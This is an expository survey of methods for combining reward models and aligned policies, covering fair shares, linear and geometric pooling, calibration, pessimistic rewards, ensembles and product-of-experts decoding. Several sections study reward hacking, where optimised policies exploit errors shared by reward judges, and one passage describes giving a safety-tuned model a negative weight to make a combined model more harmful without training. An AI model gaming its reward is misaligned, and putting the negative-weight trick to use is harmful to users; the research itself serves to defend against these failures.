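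Fair shares also depend on how many people rank each response first, which pairwise comparisons do not show. If half of a population ranks the responses A, B, C and half ranks them C, B, A, every comparison splits evenly. The same happens if half ranks them B, A, C and half ranks them C, A, B, although nobody now ranks A first. Kim and colleagues therefore use an upper bound on the share of people who rank a response first, which is the response's lowest vote share against any rival. Their rule sets probabilities in proportion to these bounds, so it gives each response one third in both populations.

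They measured the trade-off between proportionality and win rate on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people. At its most proportional setting, their rule's choices beat a random film 59.9% of the time, and every film got at least 0.487 of its fair share. Sharpening the rule towards majority winners raised the win rate to 77.8% but lowered that minimum to zero. With a small language model, the results varied by task. On questions about favourite colours, the proportional version won 62% of comparisons with the original model, against 86% for ordinary preference training. On answers in different styles, it won 84.0%, against 84.8% for ordinary training, and raised the minimum from 0.38 to 0.50 of the fair share.

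Whether a compromise is worth having depends on how good it is. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020) uses a helpful benchmark, the lottery that draws a random voter's favourite, and asks whether some option is better than that lottery in everyone's eyes. In the running example, a coin toss between A and C earns each model an average reward of (1.37 − 3.00)/2 = −0.81, while B earns 0, so B passes. If each model gave the other's favourite −1 instead of −3, the toss would earn 0.19 and B would fail. (This again assumes that the rewards are meaningful for gambles.)

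Averaging the rewards gives the same result in both cases because the two models mirror each other. When they don't, it can favour a response even though most members would prefer the lottery. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, studies agents that repeatedly realign their policies while observing one another, with no truth to discover. In his example, one agent with a quarter of the influence gives three responses rewards of 6, 0 and 0.3, and two others give them 0, 1 and 0.5.

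If in each round the agents use a geometric average of the current policies they observe as the reference model, and judge responses against a fixed standard, all three converge on the first response. Its weighted score is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, compared with 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 for the second. The two agents who together hold three quarters of the influence get the response they like least, whereas the lottery would have given each of them an average of 0.75. If the agents instead judge responses by how often those responses beat the current policies, a strong preference counts for no more than a certain win, and the second response prevails. If every agent keeps its own fixed reference model, they never agree.

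If the 6 reflects a real difference in how much is at stake, outvoting that agent would be a mistake, as it would be for a safety model that has detected a lethal dose. But if the 6 is an accident of scale, the model with the largest numbers determines the result when the scores are averaged.

Fair shares make most sense for people who have an equal claim on the system and differ in taste, not for objectives such as safety that every response should meet. Even among people, a model can get the overall shares right but misjudge what each group prefers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two groups, one that chooses option A 80% of the time and another that chooses it 20% of the time. A model that swaps these figures matches the population as a whole perfectly but is wrong about both groups.

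### Leaving the objectives uncombined

Developers do not have to settle the conflict in advance if the system can find out who is asking or which trade-off a particular use calls for. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that train several reward models for different parts of the population, or that use a handful of a user's choices to infer how that user weights shared reward components.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) analyses what developers lose by fixing the weights too early. It compares a policy trained on one weighted sum with a system that keeps the original model and selects the best response once the weights are known. If the training weights and the later weights favour different responses, and the KL penalty is weak enough, the trained policy does worse. It concentrates so heavily on the best response under the training weights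 that it rarely produces the best response under the later ones.

In the running example, the uniform reference model produces A one time in three, but with equal weights and β = 0.1 the policy produces it about once in 3,300 responses. Suppose an expert user, for whom the dangerous step is routine, should get weights of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety. A is then the best response, but a scorer that selects among the policy's responses would need thousands of samples to find it.

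Gans's comparison makes waiting to set the weights look better than it is, because it ignores the resources needed to search every response. He acknowledges that training with fixed weights is better when the objective is stable, or when developers lack the resources to sample and score many candidates for each request. If they must fix the weights early, he recommends a stronger KL penalty, which preserves more of the alternatives.

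With the geometric pool, developers can wait without such a search by keeping the separately aligned policies and choosing the exponents at deployment. At the exact optimum, this gives the same policy as training on the corresponding weighted sum. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and β = 1, the pool gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02. Developers can't recover these probabilities from the equally weighted policy, which treats A and C identically. The drawback is having to run several models for each response.

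Users can also exploit flexible weights, for example by setting the weight on safety to zero. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that one policy for everyone may be preferable where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. Developers can therefore fix a minimum standard of safety during training and weight length, tone and level of detail for each user.

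## Overconfident models and shared errors

When several models score the same quality, they disagree because some are mistaken or lack information that others have. The combining rule determines how much one bad estimate can distort the combined score.

### One extreme probability

Suppose both models in the running example estimate which response is best, and the safety model cuts its probability for A to one in a million. A then gets 0.395 in the linear pool and 0.003 in the geometric pool, as an earlier section showed.

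If the safety model is right, perhaps because A contains a lethal dose, the linear pool is much worse. But the safety model may have misjudged A, perhaps because of the word "kill" in an explanation of how to kill a frozen computer program. The geometric pool is then worse, because it nearly removes a good answer due to one model's mistake.

The choice depends on how often the safety model is right and how bad each mistake is. If producing a dangerous A is a hundred times as bad as withholding a good one, the geometric pool does better as long as the safety model has more than about a 1% chance of being right. If the two mistakes are equally bad, that chance has to be above 50%.

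However, the geometric pool favours whichever model is more extreme, which isn't always the more cautious one. If the safety model returns to its original probabilities and the helpfulness model gives B and C one chance in a million each, the geometric pool produces A 98.7% of the time, even though the safety model gives A only a 1% chance. The linear pool produces A 50.5% of the time.

Developers can limit this effect by setting a minimum for each model's probabilities. With a minimum of 0.001, the extreme safety model lowers A to 0.09 instead of 0.003. But the minimum weakens a correct warning as much as a false one, so it helps only if the models' most extreme probabilities are unreliable.

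### Why averages are underconfident

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) shows that any non-trivial weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated.

The earlier example of the coin with an unknown bias shows why. When two people who watched different tosses both say 2/3, the coin lands heads 3/4 of the time, and when both say 1/3, it lands heads 1/4 of the time. Each person is calibrated alone, but their average is too close to one half because averaging doesn't count the agreement between two separate tosses as extra evidence.

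The general reason takes a few lines. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, let p and q be two calibrated forecasts, and let m be their average. Calibration implies that Cov(Y, p) = Var(p) and Cov(Y, q) = Var(q), and that both forecasts have the same mean. It follows that

Cov(Y, m) = Var(m) + E[(p − q)²]/4

The last term would be zero if m were calibrated, but it is positive if the forecasts sometimes differ, so the event's frequency changes by more than the pool does. In the coin example, the pool moves 1/6 away from 1/2 when it should move 1/4.

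For quantities such as temperature, the same fault makes the pooled distribution too wide. Suppose two normal forecasts each have a standard deviation of 2, with one centred on 18 degrees and the other on 22. Their linear pool has a standard deviation of 2.8, because its spread includes the distance between the forecasts as well as the uncertainty within each. Their geometric pool is centred on 20 with a standard deviation of 2. According to *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, the linear pool tends to become more underconfident as the forecasters' means spread out. The paper proposes leaving out the lowest and highest forecasts.

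The underconfidence that averaging adds can be useful when the members are overconfident. Suppose the two coin-watchers overreact, saying 3/4 after heads and 1/4 after tails. Neither is calibrated, but their average now is. It gives 3/4 when both saw heads, 1/2 when they saw different results, and 1/4 when both saw tails. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) uses this effect to help explain why the linear pool has succeeded so often in practice despite its theoretical faults.

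Ranjan and Gneiting correct the linear pool by passing its output through a beta distribution's cumulative function, an S-shaped curve with two adjustable parameters. With both set to 2, the curve raises 2/3 to 0.74 and leaves 1/2 unchanged, which nearly fixes the original coin example. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, explains that forecasters can fit the curve and the weights together to past outcomes. It also reports that a version of the method beat equally weighted averaging on both calibration and sharpness (how concentrated the forecasts are).

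### Making a pool more extreme

Forecasters call this correction extremising. For a yes-or-no question with an even prior, they usually multiply the pool's log-odds by a number above 1. With a geometric pool, this means letting the exponents sum to more than 1. The coin-watchers need a factor of 1.58 to turn odds of 2 to 1 into odds of 3 to 1, so each of the two forecasts should have an exponent of 0.79.

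The adjustment has to move the combined probability away from the prior, which may not be 50%. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 10%, and two experts with independent evidence both raise it to 20%. Multiplying their odds and correcting for the prior, as Neyman does, gives 36%. Doubling the log-odds of 20% without that correction gives 6%, which is below the prior even though both experts' evidence supports the event.

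A model's exponent should depend on its overconfidence as well as its overlap with other models. If a model's log-odds are twice as extreme as its evidence warrants, its exponent should be half what it would otherwise be. Two models with independent evidence would normally have exponents of 1 each, but if both are overconfident by this amount, the right exponents are one half each, which gives the ordinary geometric pool with equal weights. An exponent above 1 makes sense mainly when the model is underconfident, for example because it is a linear pool of several others.

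For aligned policies, larger exponents act like a smaller KL penalty, so extremising amplifies the reward models' errors along with their evidence.

The forecasting evidence mostly favours the geometric pool. Neyman reports that it typically outperformed the linear pool on real forecasts in Satopää et al. (2014), and that extremising improved it further both there and in Sevilla (2021). He calls geometric pooling with extremising a state-of-the-art method, but notes that the plain linear pool often beats more sophisticated methods because they overfit. These results are a reason to try geometric pooling on estimates of fact, such as whether a program will pass its tests. They are weaker evidence about policies, because forecasters are rewarded for accuracy and policies for high scores.

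### Learning the weights from outcomes

If developers can eventually check the answers, they can learn which models to weight more heavily. Neyman and Roughgarden study this problem for the geometric pool. In each round, an algorithm chooses the weights before it sees the experts' forecasts. After the outcome occurs, the algorithm incurs a loss of −log P, where P is the probability the pool gave that outcome. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed weights in hindsight.

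Researchers have long known algorithms for the linear pool whose regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but one overconfident expert can make low regret impossible for the geometric pool. For example, two experts might start with equal weights in a game of 100 rounds. In the first round, one expert gives the true outcome a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ and the other gives it one half. The geometric pool loses about 50, while the linear pool would lose 1.4. If the second expert is perfect from then on, the best fixed weights lose 0.7 in total, and the algorithm can never make up the difference.

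Neyman and Roughgarden therefore assume that the experts are calibrated. A calibrated expert can still give the true outcome a tiny probability, but this happens only as often as that probability implies. Under this assumption, they give an algorithm whose expected regret grows no faster than √T log T over T rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The result still holds under some miscalibration, as long as no expert understates a probability by more than a constant factor.

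Evidence suggests that modern neural networks trained to minimise log loss are well calibrated. This calibration doesn't automatically carry over to an aligned policy, whose probabilities become more extreme whenever developers lower β. The method suits critics that predict something checkable, such as whether expert reviewers will find an error, but it can't set the balance between helpfulness and safety.

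### Pessimism about uncertain rewards

Developers can rarely check a reward model's scores against a known outcome, so they often train several models on the same data and measure how much their scores vary. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with identical settings and found that they gave widely different scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman.

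Noise in reward scores matters because training favors responses with high scores, including those that are high by mistake. In a simulation by Banerjee and colleagues with three possible responses, the worst response had the most uncertain score. A policy trained on the noisy scores did worse than the starting policy 39% of the time. When the KL penalty was larger for responses with more uncertain scores, this happened 0.15% of the time. However, this penalty also reduces the gain from training when the scores are accurate.

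Another approach is to lower the reward itself wherever it is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a general formula for this. They replace the single score r for a response with a distribution p over possible scores. An imaginary adversary may swap p for a worse distribution Q, but pays β KL(Q ‖ p) for doing so. The pessimistic reward is the lowest value the adversary can reach:

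minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p)

This is the KL-penalised training objective turned upside down, and the same method solves it. Let Q\* be proportional to p(r) exp(−r/β). The expression then equals

β KL(Q ‖ Q\*) − β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

The first term is zero when Q equals Q\* and positive otherwise, so the pessimistic reward is −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]. For an ensemble, p gives each model's score equal probability, and the formula becomes the smooth minimum from the section on limiting trade-offs, apart from a constant.

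Three familiar rules follow from it. When β is very large, the adversary can hardly change anything, so the result is the mean. When β approaches zero, the lowest score dominates the average of exponentials, so the result is the minimum. In between, expanding the logarithm gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, plus smaller terms that vanish if p is a normal distribution.

Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and the KL penalty, so they don't have to tune a separate penalty on variance, although they acknowledge that the two values need not be equal. In the table, eight of ten reward models score a response 2 and the other two score it −1, so the mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44.

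| β | Pessimistic reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) | Optimistic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 | 1.47 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 1.79 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −5.80 | 1.98 |

At the smallest β, subtracting the variance gives a reward far below the lowest score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues still recommend this approximation as a default, because the smaller terms it leaves out are hard to estimate with a small ensemble. With five models, even the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%.

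The last column shows the optimistic counterpart, β log E_p[exp(r/β)], which rises with uncertainty. It comes from treating exp(r/β) as evidence, as Korbak and colleagues do, and averaging it over the possible scores. The resulting policy is proportional to π₀ times the average of exp(rᵢ/β). This is a linear pool of the separately aligned policies, with weights proportional to their constants Zᵢ, so mixing policies is the optimistic way to handle an uncertain reward.

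This is consistent with the linear pool's resistance to extreme models, which mainly protects good answers from being wrongly scored low. In reward hacking, the danger is a score that is too high. Suppose nine of ten models score a piece of gibberish at 0 and the tenth scores it at 20. With β = 1, the optimistic reward is 17.7, the mean is 2, the pessimistic reward is 0.1 and the minimum is 0. A linear pool with equal weights limits the damage better than the optimistic reward, because the faulty model determines only a tenth of the output, but the other nine models' scores don't prevent gibberish in that tenth.

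If p described the uncertainty correctly, the mean would be the right reward to train on, because the expected value of the training objective depends only on each response's mean reward. The argument for pessimism is that p is itself an estimate, and it is likely to be least accurate for the unusual responses that training discovers. The right amount of pessimism then depends on how wrong p is, which can't be determined from the formula.

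Developers can also apply the minimum to policies. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) divide the preference data into separate parts and train a policy on each. After adjusting for each policy's free constant, they give every response a probability proportional to the lowest that any policy gives it. To sample, they draw a response from one policy and accept it with a probability equal to the lowest value for that response divided by that policy's own value. Without the adjustment, the lowest values in the running example are 0.01, 0.20 and 0.01, which sum to 0.22, so sampling takes between four and five attempts on average, and it would take more if the policies disagreed more.

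For finite sets of prompts and responses, Barla and colleagues prove that the trained policy is competitive with any policy whose responses are well covered by the data, even if other responses are poorly covered. They also report improvements over ordinary preference training in models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Training the policies on separate parts of the data gives them different sampling errors, but if all the labellers prefer long answers, every policy learns that bias.

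### What the first ensembles achieved

Later experiments on reward hacking followed the design of Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2023), who used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and optimised against a smaller one. The gold score rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether ensembles of roughly three to ten models could prevent the fall. They compared three rules for combining the models' scores, which were the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), the cautious rules substantially reduced the problem, especially when the preference labels were noisy.

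Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared ensembles whose members had different random seeds from pretraining onwards with ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. The separately pretrained ensembles held up better under optimisation, but policies still exploited faults that all the members shared. Hahami and colleagues add that, in these experiments, taking the minimum of the members' scores could do worse than taking the mean when an ensemble was small or its members were too alike.

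Many later ensembles save computation by training several small output layers on one shared language model, which makes shared faults more likely. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares such designs with other ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. It finds that the underlying model's size and starting point matter most, and that much of the earlier work would have benefited from starting with a model already tuned to predict rewards.

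### Errors that every judge shares

Afrin and Shihab explain how much an average of correlated judges can help. They write judge j's score for a response as the response's true quality q, plus an offset for the prompt, plus an error eⱼ. If there are J judges, each error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the average score has an error variance of σ²/J_eff, where

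J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

This is the effective number of judges. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and adding more judges with that correlation never raises the effective number above 2. The exponents in Neyman's formula for equally informative experts sum to the same expression, so they should add up to the effective number of independent opinions.

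Afrin and Shihab cite Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which found that a panel of nine frontier models from seven families amounted to about two independent votes.

Disagreement between the judges doesn't reveal the shared part of the error. If the judges have the same prompt offsets, the expected variance of their scores around the average is

σ² (J − 1)(1 − ρ)/J

The judges' expected disagreement and the error variance of their average add up to σ², the error variance of a single judge. If σ² is fixed, more disagreement means a more accurate average, because the judges' separate errors cancel. A penalty on disagreement then applies to errors that averaging already reduces and misses the errors the judges share. It can still help if σ² is larger for strange responses, since the judges will disagree more about those.

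Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can find the shared error. For any function h of the response that averages zero, the scores would be the same if the true quality were q + h instead of q and every judge's error were lower by h. For example, if five judges all give long answers two extra points, we can't tell from the scores whether people value length or all five judges are wrong.

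Only outside information can separate the two cases, and it has errors of its own. Researchers often compare a panel of judges with one stronger judge. If the stronger judge scores a good answer too low, all the judges in the panel appear to have scored it too high, so the stronger judge's mistake looks like an error the panel shares. Two outside measures with independent errors would solve this, because only the panel's real errors would show up consistently against both. But two held-out reward models that Afrin and Shihab tried had a rank correlation of only 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

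### How search finds the errors

In best-of-K sampling, a model writes K responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. Let z be the error in the average score and v a bound on its spread, equal to its variance if z is normal. For any positive λ, the expected largest error among K responses satisfies

E[max z] ≤ (1/λ) log(K exp(λ²v/2)) = (log K)/λ + λv/2

The inequality holds because the exponential of the largest error is at most the sum of all K exponentials. Choosing λ to minimize the bound gives √(2v log K). On average, the winning response's score therefore exceeds its true quality by at most this amount, apart from the prompt offset, and its true quality is at most twice this amount below that of the best of the K responses.

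With σ² = 1, the limit on overstatement for 32 responses is 2.6 for one judge, 2.0 for five judges with a correlation of 0.5, and 1.2 for five independent judges. Going from 32 responses to 1,024 raises each limit by only 41%. The actual overstatement may be much smaller. The limits hold only if the judges' errors stay centred on zero with the same spread as the search continues. Reinforcement learning can break that condition, because the policy changes in response to the scores and may reach responses on which every judge is wrong in the same direction.

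Afrin and Shihab then examined real reward models and found, in one audit, that a panel of four models from three families was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. With 32 responses from each of two small language models, using four judges instead of one reduced the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The loss of quality relative to the best response fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45, respectively. Another reward model supplied the "true" quality here, so its errors make the judges' errors appear to overlap more than they do.

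The other audit used school mathematics problems, where the answers can be checked exactly. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and five reward models scored them:

| Rule | Problems on which it chose a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 7.5% |
| Mean | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Mean with a penalty for uncertainty | 10.8% |
| Weights based on the judges' correlations | 10.8% |

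The last three rules differed from the mean by only one problem, and no rule differed from it reliably. Averaged over every possible panel, five judges chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one judge did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). A perfect selector would have reached 37%, so most of the shortfall came from errors that none of these rules could remove.

The test is narrow because the language model solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, and a stronger model might reveal differences between the rules. Still, it gives developers little reason to expect much from applying a more sophisticated formula to the same five judges. Adding a check that fails in a different way, such as running the program or verifying the arithmetic, would provide information missing from the judges' scores.

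## Evidence from combining models during text generation

In theory, developers who keep a separately aligned model for each reward can choose the weights at deployment without any loss, because the geometric pool of these models matches a model trained on the weighted sum of the rewards. This match may not hold exactly in practice, because the trained models are imperfect and generate text one token at a time.

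Product-of-experts decoding repeats four steps for each token:

1. Run every model on the prompt and the text so far. Each model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit.
2. Multiply each model's logits by its weight and add up the results for each token.
3. Exponentiate the totals and divide by their sum to get probabilities.
4. Sample a token or take the most probable one, and add it to the text.

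Logits are log-probabilities plus a constant, so adding two models' logits multiplies their probabilities, up to normalization. Suppose one model gives "yes", "no" and "perhaps" logits of 3, 0 and 2, and another gives them 0, 3 and 2. The averages are 1.5, 1.5 and 2, so "perhaps" gets a probability of 0.45 and the other two get 0.27 each.

The method needs models that share a vocabulary, and Liu and colleagues note that combining two of them doubles decoding time and memory use.

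### A rule for any penalty

Shi and colleagues derive this method from a more general rule. They let developers replace the KL penalty with the average of f(π/π₀) over the reference model's responses, where f is a convex function. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero shows that the policy aligned to reward i satisfies

rᵢ(y) = β f′(πᵢ(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant

Each policy therefore reveals its own reward, apart from the constant. The policy for the weighted sum of rewards satisfies the same kind of equation, so

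f′(π\*/π₀) = w₁ f′(π₁/π₀) + … + wₙ f′(πₙ/π₀) − Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. To combine the policies, one applies f′ to each ratio, takes the weighted average, subtracts Z and undoes f′. For the KL penalty, f′(t) is log t + 1, so the rule averages logarithms and gives the geometric pool.

Reversing the KL divergence makes f′(t) = −1/t, so the rule averages reciprocals. In the running example with a uniform reference model, this gives B a probability of 0.96, compared with 0.53 under the geometric pool.

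Under the KL penalty, developers can find the most probable response without computing Z, because Z only rescales the probabilities. Under other penalties, Z does more than rescale them, so leaving it out changes the answer. With the reversed penalty, dropping Z and rescaling gives B a probability of 0.84. Shi and colleagues justify leaving Z out by changing the goal. They prove that, among all responses whose combined reward reaches a certain level, the one with the highest score under the simplified formula is the most probable under the reference model, though developers can't choose that level.

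The rule also needs a penalty whose slope becomes infinite as a response's probability approaches zero. Otherwise a policy can give a response zero probability, which makes it impossible to tell how low the response's reward was. For example, suppose there is no penalty and each of two policies always produces its own favourite response. If one of two other responses is a good compromise, no method that sees only the policies can reliably find it. For this reason, Shi and colleagues advise against the squared penalty, which can lead to the linear pool.

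### Results with conflicting objectives

The 2024 experiments used models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The main baseline was "rewarded soups", which averages the models' parameters instead of their predictions. This takes less compute because only one model has to run, but it is not guaranteed to work in general. For example, flipping the signs of two matrices in an attention layer can leave a model's behaviour unchanged but ruin the model produced by averaging it with another.

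One test used copies of Llama 2 7B aligned to separate rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights, combining the models' predictions gave 12.8% more reward overall than averaging their parameters. It did worse than training a new model on the weighted sum of the rewards when the objectives were harmlessness and humour. On summaries of Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and another for faithfulness, combining predictions generally beat both alternatives across eleven settings of the weights.

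These scores came from reward models, so they can't rule out reward hacking, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that higher rewards alone don't prove a method better. Another experiment used ordinary benchmarks. It combined a 7B model tuned for code with two 13B models, one tuned for safety and the other for general answer quality:

| Model, or weights on code, safety and general | Reasoning | Mathematics | Toxicity (lower is better) | Code |
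|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code model | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 41.7 |
| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 26.2 |
| General model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 22.0 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 55.0 | 49.0 | 0.63 | 35.4 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 0.58 | 45.1 |

All three combinations reasoned better than any single model, and the last one also wrote better code than the code model. But the combination with nearly equal weights scored worse on coding than any of the three models alone. The results depend heavily on the weights, so a developer would need tests like these to choose them.

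The weights can also be negative. Shi and colleagues gave a helpful model a weight of 5 and a safe model a weight of −4, which rewards the system for being unsafe. The harmlessness score fell from −8.3 with the helpful model alone to −14.9 with the combination, while helpfulness hardly changed. Averaging the models' parameters with the same weights produced a model that repeated one word. Anyone who can run a safety-tuned model can therefore use it to make another model more harmful, without any training.

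Shi and colleagues prove a guarantee that allows for imperfect models. Suppose each trained model's log-probability for every response is within L of the ideal model's, and every model, trained or ideal, is within C of the reference model in KL divergence. The combined policy then falls short of the best one by at most 2e^C × L, in units of β. This guarantee is weak for long responses because L applies to the whole response. Errors of 0.01 per token in the same direction add up to 5 over 500 tokens.

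### Whole responses and single tokens

Even perfect models would leave another gap. The identity concerns the probabilities of whole responses, but step 3 rescales the probabilities at every token.

Suppose a user asks about changing a dose, and there are three possible two-word answers, "Take more", "Take less" and "Ask first". Both models start with "Take" 60% of the time and "Ask" 40% of the time. After "Take", one model gives "more" 0.99 and "less" 0.01, and the other reverses them. After "Ask", both always write "first". With equal weights, the two ways of multiplying give very different results:

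| Answer | First model | Second model | Pooling each token | Pooling whole responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take more | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.30 | 0.115 |
| Take less | 0.006 | 0.594 | 0.30 | 0.115 |
| Ask first | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.77 |

Pooling whole responses favours the only answer that is reasonably likely under both models. Pooling each token gives the same probabilities here as the linear pool, so 60% of the time the system produces an answer that is very unlikely under one of the models. The system chooses the first word without accounting for the models' disagreement about the second. After it writes "Take", neither continuation has much support from both models, but rescaling the probabilities hides this.

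The correct probability for the next token s is proportional to

P₁(s)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(s)^wₙ × Z(s)

where Z(s) is the sum, over every way of finishing the text after s, of the weighted geometric mean of the models' probabilities for that ending. It measures how much the models will agree later. In the example it is 0.20 after "Take" and 1 after "Ask". Decoding token by token leaves this factor out, which does no harm when it is about the same for every token.

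The linear pool avoids this problem, because its changing weights depend only on the words already written.

*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in GPT-2, a real but old and small model. The researchers gave it two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for endings that suited both. Pooling token by token gave too much probability to endings like "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word after either prompt. Pooling whole endings favoured names like Carl Sagan. The researchers then scored 200 endings with a prompt that asked for a favourite "physicist and author". The correlation with these scores was 0.96 for pooling whole endings and 0.09 for pooling token by token.

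### Correcting the difference

Beam search can help developers who want only the best response. It keeps several partial answers and compares their total scores without rescaling at each step. In the dosing example, keeping two partial answers is enough to find "Ask first", whereas taking the best token each time starts with "Take" and can't go back.

Developers can sample from the whole-response pool using importance sampling. They generate many responses token by token, then weight each one by its score in that pool divided by the probability of generating it. "Ask first" gets a weight of 1 and the other two answers get 0.20, which restores the pool's proportions.

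Chan and colleagues cite a result that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the two distributions. In the dosing example the divergence is 0.28, which is negligible. But an answer containing 50 independent choices of this kind would have a divergence of about 14, and e¹⁴ is over a million.

Sequential Monte Carlo reduces this computation by correcting the sample during generation. It extends many partial answers together, updates their weights after each token, and occasionally copies those with high weights and drops those with low ones. With ten partial answers and three models, each step takes thirty model evaluations instead of three. Chan and colleagues found that using more partial answers could improve the results, as one would expect if the errors of token-level pooling matter in practice.

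Token-level pooling can give results close to those of retraining. Liu and colleagues used it to combine a reference model with one aligned model, imitating a change in the KL penalty, and compared the results with new models trained with the changed penalty. In a toy task that rewarded summaries of a certain length, both methods produced similar ranges of lengths. On Reddit summaries, with another language model as the judge, both did about equally well against the reference model, even when the weight on the aligned model was well above 1. At a weight of 10, however, a chat model began to run its words together. These tests involved a single reward, so the combined models conflicted less than a helpfulness model and a safety model would.

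### Choosing among finished responses

Another way around the problem is to let one model write complete responses and use the pool only to choose between them. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* does this with a "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool" (SLOP). The pool can have negative weights, as well as weights large enough to make its probability distribution much more concentrated than those of its members.

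The reference model p₁ first writes n candidates. Each candidate then gets the score

(w₁ − 1) log p₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ

where each s is another language model's log-probability or a reward model's score. The 1 is subtracted because the candidates came from p₁, which has already counted it once. The system picks a candidate with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, or simply takes the highest. As n grows, the first method approaches the exact pool, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. It can't find a good response that the reference model never writes, though.

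Wang and colleagues tune the weights on a small set of prompts whose answers they can check. They start every weight at 1 and adjust the weights step by step so that the pool selects correct answers more often.

In the first test, the researchers deliberately used a bad reward. The task was ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with two to five options. A vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, answered 63.4% correctly when sampled and 66.1% when it always gave its most probable answer. The researchers paired it with an artificial reward that picked the right answer at a rate they controlled. They fitted the two weights on 200 questions and tested the result on the other 4,041.

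Following the reward alone was only as accurate as the reward, so the system did badly when the reward was bad. The calibrated pool generally did better than either the language model or the reward alone. When the reward was very accurate, the weight on the language model fell close to zero. When the reward was right less than about 40% of the time, which is roughly what guessing achieves, its weight became negative. Such a reward usually favors a wrong answer, so giving it a negative weight helps to rule that answer out. Without negative weights, the pool ignored such a reward and matched the language model's accuracy.

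This shows that 200 checked answers can be enough to detect a faulty reward if it has the same faults on new questions. Reward hacking is harder to detect, because a reward can be accurate on ordinary responses and fail on the unusual ones that training produces.

The second test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and four small language models. Each model in turn wrote up to 200 answers per problem, and all four scored them. The weights again came from 200 problems, with 1,119 left for testing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over different numbers of candidates:

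| Model writing the answers | Single answer | Best simple selection | Calibrated pool, sampled | Calibrated pool, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

"Simple selection" means taking the candidate with the highest score from one of the scoring models or from their unweighted sum. Selection of any kind gives most of the improvement over a single answer. Calibrating the weights adds one to three points for the three weaker models and nothing for Phi, the strongest.

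The fitted weights suggest this is because the pool's scores for the weaker models' answers depended largely on Phi's. When Gemma wrote the answers, Phi's weight was 34 and the next highest was 10. When Qwen2 wrote them, Phi's weight was 35 and two of the others were negative. A developer who has Phi would do better to have it write the answers, since a single answer from Phi is right more often than the best of 200 from any of the other models.

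(The scores in this test were log-probabilities per token, which stops the pool from favouring short answers. It also means that the pool is no longer exactly a product of the models' probabilities.)

### How correlation limits the gain

Wang and colleagues also work out the best weights for a simplified case, in which questions have yes-or-no answers and the models' log-odds in favour of the correct answer follow a joint normal distribution across questions, with means μ and covariance matrix Σ. A weighted sum of the log-odds picks the right answer when it is positive. The best weights therefore maximise the sum's mean divided by its standard deviation, which makes them proportional to Σ⁻¹μ.

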